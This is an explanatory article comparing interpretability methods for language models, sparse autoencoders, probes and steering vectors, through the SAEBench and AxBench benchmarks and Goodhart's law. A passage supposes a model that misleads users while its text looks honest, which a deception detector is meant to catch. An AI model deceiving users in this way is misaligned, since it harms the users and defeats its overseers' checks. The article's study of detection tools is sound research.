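# Choosing interpretability methods by their scores on behavioral benchmarks

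## What is being ranked, and what the worry is

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the networks behind AI chat assistants. A good part of the work is building tools that turn the numbers inside a running model into something a person can use, such as a warning that a text is about weapons or a control that makes the model write more formally. There are now many competing tools, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

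Most of those tasks concern things that a person could also find out by reading the model's inputs and outputs. But people who care about AI safety want interpretability mainly for cases where reading them is not enough.

### Activations, and what researchers do with them

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. The list at a given layer is called an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this list as a shared channel in which each layer reads the current numbers, computes something from them and adds the result. An activation at layer 12 is therefore the token's starting list plus everything the first twelve layers have added.

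An activation is a vector in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Single coordinates tend to be hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in the space, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. All the methods below rely on it.

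A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label. To train a probe for French, they label texts as French or not, run the model on them, save the activations x from one layer, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that sigmoid(w·x + b) is near 1 for French texts and near 0 for the rest. (The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.) Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study a network layer by layer. They found that the classes were steadily easier to separate with a linear rule in deeper layers.

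An even simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations on texts with the concept and subtract their average on texts without it. The result is called the difference-in-means. For example, if activations had only three numbers, and texts about bridges averaged (5, 4, 0) in French and (2, 0, 0) in English, the difference-in-means for French would be (3, 4, 0).

Steering uses such a vector to change what the model writes. While the model runs, the researcher replaces x with x + αw at some layer, where w is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The later layers then work with the altered values. In the toy case, adding (3, 4, 0) to the English average gives (5, 4, 0), and if the hypothesis holds, the model should shift toward French. The vector can be a difference-in-means, the weights of a probe, or a vector trained directly on examples of the wanted text. *AXBENCH* (Wu,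 Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering toward them, uses most of its vectors for both tasks.

All of this starts from a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with a direction and a rule for when it is active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the basic design in three lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

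- Encoder: z = ReLU(E x + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = D z + c
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, with one strength per latent, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its latent's direction (a column of the matrix D) and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training lowers the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the strengths.

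Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active at once, small. But a count changes in jumps and has no slope for training to follow, so training penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths instead. As Barez and colleagues explain, the network could reduce this penalty without switching any latents off, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1.

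Suppose a dictionary of four latents, with the constants b and c set to zero, encodes the activation x = (5, 4, 0.1). One latent has the direction (1, 0, 0) and encoder weights (1, −0.75, 0), so its strength is 5 − 3 = 2. Another has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and encoder weights (0, 1.25, 0), so its strength is 5. The other two stay at zero. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 4, 0), which is close to x. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 for the error plus 1.4 for the penalty. A latent with the direction (0, 0, 1) could supply the missing 0.1, but training favors leaving it off because it would reduce the error by 0.01 and add 0.02 to the penalty.

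Researchers then describe each latent based on the texts on which it is active, though these days a language model usually writes the description. Suppose the latent with strength 2 is active on text about bridges and the one with strength 5 on French. The French latent points the same way as the difference-in-means computed above, since (3, 4, 0) is five times (0.6, 0.8, 0), but finding it required no text labeled as French. The example also shows why single coordinates are misleading, since the first coordinate of x is 5, of which 2 comes from bridges and 3 from French.

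SAEs are attractive because they might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for. For a concept that researchers have already picked out, Barez and colleagues consider probes and other methods trained on labels more direct.

### Why these methods need outside tests

The two directions in the toy example were chosen in advance, so anyone can check that the SAE found them. But nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, or even whether there is a single true set. Researchers have ground-truth features only in synthetic data.

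The training loss cannot settle the question either. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still explain nothing, because it could act as a lookup table with a separate latent for every activation. Real SAEs fall well short of that extreme, but there are signs that their dictionaries are partly arbitrary. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match. They advise presenting an SAE's latents as one workable decomposition of the activations rather than as the true features.

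The field relies on proxy metrics, which are scores that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how these metrics influence research. Someone changes the activation function or the penalty and shows a small gain on the metrics, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. The gains compound if the metrics rank SAEs correctly, but otherwise researchers spend effort on changes that only look like improvements and can miss real ones.

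Probes have a different problem. Labels exist, so accuracy is easy to compute, but it is hard to say what a high accuracy means. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings. A central one, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), is that probes detect correlations rather than variables that the model's computation depends on. A probe for French might be detecting accented letters, or it might have found a direction that tracks French accurately but that the rest of the network doesn't use.

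### Labels, outputs and structure

Scores on practical tasks get discussed as if they all measured how good a method is. They can measure at least three different things.

Label prediction is the ability to tell from a model's activations whether a text has some property, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge. Output control is the ability to change what the model writes in an intended way. Recovery of internal structure means correctly describing how the model represents and computes things, whether or not this shows in its outputs.

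Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only after reverse-engineering the network. A second network could instead add the numbers and carry, as a person would. Both networks would give the same answer to every question, and a probe for the correct sum could score equally well on both, so only a method that recovers structure would tell them apart.

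A direction may also predict a label very well but have no effect when a researcher steers with it. Even a direction that steers well can be a small part of how the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example. Researchers have found a single direction that pushes a model toward or away from refusing requests, but this does not establish that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

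A tool's output is *redundant with behavior* when the model's observed inputs and outputs already supply the same information. Suppose a company runs a deception detector on the activations from 1,000 conversations. In 40 of them, the model makes a claim that a document in the same conversation plainly contradicts. The detector flags exactly those 40. Its accuracy is perfect, but a careful reader of the transcripts would have found the same 40. A more useful detector would also flag a 41st conversation, in which the text looks honest but the model is misleading the user. If the benchmark's labels come from people reading the text, that flag counts as a false alarm, and the more useful detector gets the lower score.

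Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, make the idea precise. Someone tries to predict a model's yes-or-no output on a new input. They have a transcript of earlier questions and answers, perhaps the model's own explanation of its decisions, and perhaps the output of an interpretability tool. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer when the new input, the transcript and any explanation are already known. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool adds nothing, even if its output looks impressive. Zhong and colleagues warn that an evaluation that doesn't compare accuracy with and without the tool can credit the tool with a success that questioning the model would have matched. They call this error the elicitation confounder.

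Redundancy depends on how much behavior someone has observed, so a tool that is informative to someone who has read ten transcripts may be redundant once they have read ten thousand. Even then, it may be worth running because it takes less work than reading. The bound applies only to predicting outputs. A tool that reveals the Fourier method inside the adding network would not improve the predictions of someone who can already add, but it is not redundant in this sense because it supplies a fact that the sums do not contain.

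### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: picking the highest score also picks for the error in the score, so the winner's true quality tends to fall short of what its score suggests.
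- Extremal: very high scores can occur under conditions unlike those in which people first saw score and goal go together, and under the new conditions the link may fail.
- Causal: somebody raises the score by a route that does not run through the goal, so the score goes up and the goal stays where it was.
- Adversarial: other parties with aims of their own respond to the metric, and what they do breaks its connection with the goal.

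Choosing the top method from a list of finished ones involves only selection, which is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. The causal effect requires someone to intervene, such as a team that keeps adjusting its SAE until its benchmark score rises. The adversarial effect requires someone with a different goal, such as an author who needs a publishable result.

How much harm follows depends on how the score's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the simplest case, where the score equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. Knowing which case applies requires seeing the errors. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*,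 which is about training AI systems in general, Maier, Maier and David (2025) stress that nobody can see them when the goal itself has no formula. SAE quality in a real language model has no formula either, so the errors in its scores can't be seen.

Interpretability researchers have already applied the law to their own scores. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) concerns the descriptions that pipelines attach to latents. Pipelines choose a description by how well a language model can use it to predict when the latent is active. A broad description can score well while fitting many other latents equally well. The paper finds a collision rate of 82.1% in a set of descriptions written by human experts, and it argues that automated pipelines probably do no better.

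The worry is that scores on task benchmarks differ from the goal in a consistent direction, not just at random. A benchmark needs labels, and people can most easily label texts and outputs because they can see them. A method therefore gets full credit for agreeing with the visible text but no credit for finding structure that nobody has labeled. If researchers choose methods this way over several rounds, the tools they keep might be ones that repeat what the transcripts already show.

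A reasonable reply is that an SAE that had found the directions a model uses should also be able to detect French and steer toward it, so a poor score on such easy tasks is some evidence that it found something else. On this view, task scores mostly weed out failures, and a researcher who ignores them has no protection against results that are appealing but wrong. Whether choosing methods by their task scores favors the redundant ones depends on how often, among the methods researchers actually compare, those that do well on the scored tasks also recover internal structure. The argument so far does not settle that.

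## How SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders

Before SAEBench, researchers who proposed a new kind of SAE mostly judged it by how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues doubted that small gains on this measure made SAEs more useful, so they assembled a suite of eight metrics, taking most from earlier studies and designing two themselves. They used the suite to score more than 200 SAEs they had trained on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Chanin describes it as the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs.

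Karvonen and colleagues group their metrics by ability: detecting concepts, being interpretable, reconstructing activations and separating different concepts. Sorting the metrics by what goes into each score is more useful for judging whether high scores favor tools that repeat visible behavior. Loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning depend on the model's own outputs. Sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation depend on human labels for texts. Automated interpretability and feature absorption measure properties of the dictionary itself.

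### Scores that depend on the model's outputs

Loss recovered measures how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its cross-entropy loss is low when it gives the actual next token a high one. Researchers run the model on web text under three conditions. The loss is H_orig when they leave the model alone, H* when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x, and H₀ when zeros replace it. The score is

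(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 10.5 when zeros replace them. The score is (2.7 − 10.5) / (2.5 − 10.5) = 0.975. A score of 1 means the loss with the reconstruction is the same as the normal loss, and 0 means it is as high as with zeros. Because zeros raise the loss so much, an SAE can score close to 1 and still make the model noticeably worse.

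A high loss recovered score also doesn't mean that the latents are meaningful. Principal component analysis, a standard way of rotating data onto new axes, reconstructs activations perfectly, but in Gemma-2-2B it needs about 2,304 directions at once, one for each dimension of the activation. A loss recovered score therefore means little without its L0, the average number of latents active per token.

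RAVEL tests whether an edit to the latents can change one fact about a thing and leave the other facts alone. The dataset comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, who built it to compare interpretability methods of many kinds. SAEBench uses two parts of it: cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. Suppose the researchers want the model to treat Paris as a Japanese city where people still speak French. They proceed as follows:

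1. The model reads "Tokyo is a city", and the SAE encodes the activation at the token "Tokyo" as a list of latent strengths.
2. The model reads "Paris is in the country of", and the SAE encodes the activation at "Paris" in the same way.
3. A mask picks out the latents that should carry the country. For those latents, the researchers overwrite the strengths for Paris with the strengths for Tokyo.
4. The decoder turns the edited list back into an activation, which goes into the model at "Paris". If the model completes the sentence with "Japan", the edit had the intended effect.
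5. They make the same edit while the model reads "People in Paris speak". If it still answers "French", the edit left the language alone.

Suppose an SAE has separate latents for "in France", "in Japan", "French spoken", "Japanese spoken" and "large city". It might encode Paris as (6, 0, 4, 0, 3) and Tokyo as (0, 7, 0, 5, 3). Replacing the first two entries for Paris with Tokyo's gives (0, 7, 4, 0, 3), the large French-speaking city in Japan that the researchers wanted. If another SAE had a single "French city" latent for both country and language, the researchers could only change both facts or neither.

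The cause score is the share of prompts on which the target fact changes to the new value, and the isolation score is the share on which the other facts stay the same. RAVEL's final score is the average of the two. An edit that does nothing would ideally get 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, and an edit that swaps Paris for Tokyo completely would get 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, so a method can score 0.5 without separating the target fact from the others. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that learns the right directions from examples of the wanted edits. Chanin measured a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B at 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. Its average of 0.706 is a little over halfway from 0.5 to 0.87.

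The mask matters because an SAE doesn't label the latents that encode the country. Huang and colleagues chose latents with a linear classifier. SAEBench instead learns the mask from 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the target and half of which reward preserving the rest. This approach comes from *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024), which found that four SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, struggled to match the model's plain neurons on this kind of task.

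A RAVEL score below 1 is hard to interpret because the SAE may not be at fault. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were difficult to separate in Llama2-7B with any of the five supervised methods they tried. If a model stores two facts together, an SAE that describes the model correctly cannot separate them. It then gets a lower score, even though Huang and colleagues regard such a failure as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge.

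The unlearning metric tests whether researchers can use an SAE to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model without harming its other knowledge. They measure how often each latent is active on biology texts and on Wikipedia, discard those active too often on Wikipedia, and keep the 10 or 20 most often active on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents is active, they set it to a large negative value, which pushes the model's activation away from that latent's direction.

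The model then answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as US history and geography. Researchers use only questions that the unedited model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options. They try 16 combinations of settings, keep those that leave accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%, and record the lowest biology accuracy among them. A high score means that the model got much worse at the biology questions but little worse at the others. Because the score comes from the best of up to 16 attempts, it partly reflects luck.

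### Scores that depend on labels

In k-sparse probing, researchers check whether a few latents can predict a label. They use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse, a product review is positive, or a text is in a particular language. For each task, they encode 4,000 training texts, average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text, and select the k latents whose averages differ most between the two classes. They then train a probe on only those latents and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. Karvonen and colleagues try k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, where a high score means the dictionary has a single latent that closely matches the concept.

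People can supply all of these labels by reading the text, and a probe may be able to do so from the activations of a model that has learned very little. In a side experiment, ordinary probes trained on all the activations of Pythia-1B, a larger relative of Pythia-160M, reached 94% accuracy. Probes trained the same way on a copy of the model with random weights still reached 84%. The random network had learned nothing, so whatever part of that 84% exceeds guessing comes from the words of the text.

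*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced the other two label-based metrics. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers first train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe therefore learns to use gender as well as profession, and it does badly on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

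The researchers then look for the latents that carry gender. They train a second probe to predict gender and rank each latent by

(d · p) × (a₁ − a₂)

where d is the latent's direction, p is the probe's weight vector, and a₁ and a₂ are the latent's average strengths on texts about women and about men. The first factor says how strongly the latent pushes the gender probe, and the second says whether it is more active for one gender. The researchers set the highest-ranking latents to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the professor-or-nurse probe again on the balanced texts. The SCR score is

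(A_edited − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

where A_biased and A_edited are the probe's accuracies before and after the edit and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the three numbers are 0.70 before, 0.80 after and 0.95 for the clean probe, the score is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The edit closed 40% of the gap.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a built-in correlation. The researchers take five professions, train a probe for each, and set the latents that matter most to one probe to zero. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other four. For example, if the attorney probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.05 on average, the score is 0.15. They repeat this for each profession and average the results. A high score means that each profession has its own latents.

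A sparse autoencoder scores well on both metrics only if a small group of latents holds the entire concept. If information about gender were spread over 300 latents, zeroing 20 would leave most of it in place. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a stronger test of isolation than RAVEL or unlearning, where changing a few important latents can be enough to alter the output. The metrics also take little compute, since they use saved activations and don't require running the model again. In a 2026 audit, however, Chanin found both of them too unreliable to use.

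### Scores that describe the dictionary

Automated interpretability measures whether a latent can be usefully described. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, GPT-4o mini is shown texts that activate the latent and writes a description of it. An LLM judge then gets the description and 14 new texts, four that activate the latent and ten sampled at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. Scores in the 70s are less impressive than they sound, because a judge that always answered "none of them" would usually get about ten of the 14 right, or 71%.

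Feature absorption is a fault that the training loss encourages. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the loss penalizes every active latent. The SAE can reduce this penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and keeping the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent might then be active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

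To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary probe for each first letter and treat its direction as the correct one. They then find the letter's main latents, starting with the one that best predicts the letter and adding others only if they clearly improve the prediction. On each word that the probe gets right, they compare the contributions of the main latents and other latents along the probe's direction. If the main latent for S contributes 1 on the word "short" and the latent for "short" contributes 3, the absorption is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The absorption is 0 if the main latents account for all of the activation's component along that direction. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average absorption over the test words, so higher is better.

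### How few of the scores are behavioral

Strictly, a benchmark score is behavioral only if it depends on what the model outputs, though people often apply the term to whole suites like SAEBench. Of its eight metrics, only loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning meet that standard. SCR and TPP also involve intervening on latents, but they measure the effect on a classifier that the researchers trained. The language model might use the same information differently or not at all.

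The label-based metrics are behavioral in a looser sense, since the labels describe texts that anyone can read. The worry about redundancy therefore applies more to them than to the strictly behavioral metrics. RAVEL comes closer to testing internal structure. A successful edit is evidence that certain latents affect one fact but not related ones, which nobody could learn just by asking the model about Paris.

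Chanin shows how much of an SAE some of these scores fail to measure. Chanin took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the directions among its latents without changing the rule for when each latent is active. For instance, the latent for French would still be active on French text, but it might now have the direction that came from the latent for bridges.

| Metric | SAE as trained | Directions shuffled |
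|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The damage did not change the scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability, because these metrics use only the rules. An SAE could score very well on both and be useless for describing what an activation consists of. The other three scores collapsed, correctly reflecting the damage.

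The metrics also differ in whether somebody has to choose a concept in advance. Six require this: the 35 labels in sparse probing, the professions and product categories in SCR and TPP, the facts in RAVEL, the first letters in absorption, and biology in unlearning. Loss recovered and automated interpretability do not, so only these two could reward an SAE for finding a concept that nobody had thought of. Loss recovered counts anything that helps the model predict text, and automated interpretability counts any latent whose pattern a language model can describe.

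### The 2025 results

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs. The basic one uses ReLU and a penalty on how strongly the latents activate. TopK SAEs keep only the K strongest latents for each activation, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Gated SAEs change the network's structure, and p-anneal SAEs change the loss. The team trained the designs on the same text in the same order, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and at six levels of L0 (the average number of latents active at once), from roughly 20 to 640.

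The seventh design, the Matryoshka SAE, did best. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as a set of nested dictionaries. In their largest version, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The training loss adds up the five errors:

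Loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. This discourages absorption. If a general latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048, it cannot go silent on "short" and leave the work to a specialized latent further down the list, because the smallest dictionary has to manage without that latent. Broad concepts therefore tend to settle in the early latents and narrow ones in the later latents. With five nested dictionaries, training takes about 50% longer.

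Among the largest SAEs at the usual L0 values, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by around 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. In a web summary, Karvonen and colleagues more cautiously call them "near best" on sparse probing. But at an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, so a researcher selecting by reconstruction alone would not have chosen them.

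Bussmann and colleagues give figures for this exchange at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

A tenfold drop in absorption seems worth losing two points of reconstruction. It is less clear how much the five wins prove together, because they are closer to one success measured several times than to five separate ones. Bussmann and colleagues designed the nested loss to reduce absorption, so the win there shows that the design works as intended. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all give higher scores to SAEs that keep a broad concept in a few latents, which the nested loss helps them do. The two papers also share authors, including Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda.

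Some evidence from outside the benchmark favors the Matryoshka design. Bussmann and colleagues generated artificial activations from 20 known features arranged in a tree, so that a child feature could occur only with its parent. A standard SAE learned parent latents that did not activate when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. The researchers built this tiny example to produce absorption, but its score measures agreement with the known features.

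At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest, and on Pythia-160M their lead on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly, which would leave little for an SAE to isolate. Later work has adopted the design, although *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that different training runs may not produce the same useful latents.

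As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most. SAEBench attributes this to larger dictionaries splitting broad concepts into narrow ones. For example, a latent for punctuation marks might be replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each of these is easy to describe, but a researcher who wants to remove punctuation has to find them all.

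No single L0 was best on every metric either. Low values often helped automated interpretability, while high values helped reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR tended to score best at values in between. Oddly, TPP favored an L0 above 400 and SCR did not, though both measure whether concepts have their own latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

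One SAEBench result reversed between versions. In the first version, released in December 2024, basic ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than newer designs. The team concluded that by optimizing reconstruction at a given sparsity, the field had adopted designs that made absorption significantly worse. The team then improved how it trained ReLU SAEs, and by March 2025 these showed the most absorption of all. It now believes the first result arose because many latents in the old ReLU SAEs were dead, meaning they were never active. The metric had ranked those SAEs correctly by absorption, but the ranking reflected a training problem and was weak evidence about the designs.

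### Few concepts, strong baselines and no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the suite, the most basic being that it can test only concepts with reliable labels. With k = 1, the 35 sparse probing tasks involve at most 35 of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary, or about 0.05%. The quality of the other latents does not affect the score. In their 2024 paper on SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that the concepts people choose may not match the model's own representations and can lead researchers to overlook important latents.

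Other methods also beat SAEs on several tasks, including RAVEL, where the supervised method reached 0.87. SAEBench still includes those tasks to cover a wide range of abilities. SAEs do beat weaker alternatives. In sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs clearly outperformed single coordinates of the activation, which reached 0.65. A high rank in SAEBench therefore means that an SAE is good compared with other SAEs, but another method may be better for the task.

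SAEBench does not combine its eight metrics into one number because their scales and noise levels differ, people want SAEs for different purposes, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Yet "best on five of eight" is itself a combined score that weights every metric equally, and it depends heavily on which metrics are in the suite. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the six metrics that start from a concept somebody chose and on neither of the other two. This would be expected if they are better SAEs and the older metrics are too crude to show it, but also if people mostly label broad concepts and the nested loss happens to favor those.

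## How AxBench scores steering and concept detection

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares them with many other tools, including the simplest, prompting the model for the text you want. It gives separate scores for detecting a concept in a text and for steering the model to write about the concept while still answering the user.

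### Concepts and examples

Every concept in AxBench began as the description of an SAE latent. Wu and colleagues took these descriptions from the website Neuronpedia, using the SAEs in GemmaScope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. They drew 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. References to the Golden Gate Bridge are a typical concept.

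This seems to favor SAEs, since they already have a latent for each concept, while the other methods have to learn it from examples. But a latent can only do well if its description is accurate, and the automated pipeline that wrote the descriptions tends to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues say this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

For each concept, the other methods learn from up to 144 examples. GPT-4o mini writes half of them by responding to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe, and working the concept into each response. The other half are Gemma's responses to unrelated instructions, which are reused for every concept. Each example costs less than $0.00006, so the full set for a concept costs under a cent.

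The detection test uses new texts, including harder ones called hard negatives. To make these, GPT-4o mini lists words that are related to the concept but have a second meaning, then writes responses that use them in that other sense. For a concept about bridges, a hard negative might be a text about the card game, which a detector that only looks for the word "bridge" would wrongly flag.

### The methods

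For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction telling the model to bring in the concept, and AxBench puts this instruction before the user's request. In the detection task, a language model rates how strongly the concept is present in the text.

Two other methods fine-tune the model on the 72 examples that contain the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices A and B, so the layer computes xW + xAB. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) keeps all the weights fixed and trains a small correction to the prompt's activations. Wu and colleagues tested both methods only on steering.

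Difference-in-means and the linear probe each use one vector w for both detection and steering. In detection, a token with activation x gets the score x·w. The SAE method uses the latent whose description matches the concept, with its encoder weights for detection and its direction for steering. In a variant, the latent is instead the one that best separates the training examples, regardless of its description.

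Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which trains a single vector w on detection and steering at once:

1. Score every token in a training text as ReLU(x·w).
2. Average the k highest scores, multiply w by that average, and add the result to every token's activation.
3. Adjust w so that the model finds the response containing the concept more probable, with a penalty on all scores outside the top k.

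If four tokens score 0, 1, 6 and 4 and k is 2, the method adds 5w at every token and penalizes the 1. If w didn't detect the concept in the text, the scores would be low and the added vector would be too small to help the model predict that text. Training therefore favors a direction that both detects the concept and makes the model produce it.

### From grades to scores

A detection method scores every token, and AxBench combines these scores into one score per text. The paper describes this score in one place as the highest token score and in another as the average. AxBench then reports the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose two texts with the concept score 9 and 4, and two without it score 5 and 1. The text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for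 guessing.

For steering, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths, writing up to 128 tokens each time. An LLM judge gives every response three grades of 0, 1 or 2: C for how well it includes the concept, I for how well it relates to the instruction, and F for how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of grades 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any grade is zero, the score is zero. When the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions it scores 0, and so does a response that repeats "bridge" a hundred times.

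For each concept, the researchers choose the steering strength that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. This removes much of the luck that comes from keeping the best of many attempts. SAEBench's unlearning metric has no such safeguard. GPT-4o mini writes AxBench's training examples and steering prompts and also grades the results, which could favor methods that learn from its writing.

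### The 2025 results

These are averages over the four layers tested across the two models. The last column shows how often each method beat the SAE on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
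| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, latent picked on training data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

(The text of the paper gives higher win rates for ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, but the ones here match the results for the four places.)

Prompting's lead over LoReFT in steering comes almost entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, the two nearly tied: prompting scored 0.698 and 0.731 at the two layers, and LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.722. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07 and LoReFT only to about 0.77.

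The SAE's average steering score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the responses scored zero, because a response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An unsteered model sometimes mentions a concept by chance, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores of 0.159 to 0.169 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts. These models and concepts are not exactly the same as those behind the SAE's score, but steering with an SAE latent chosen by its description seems to have done about as much as leaving the model alone.

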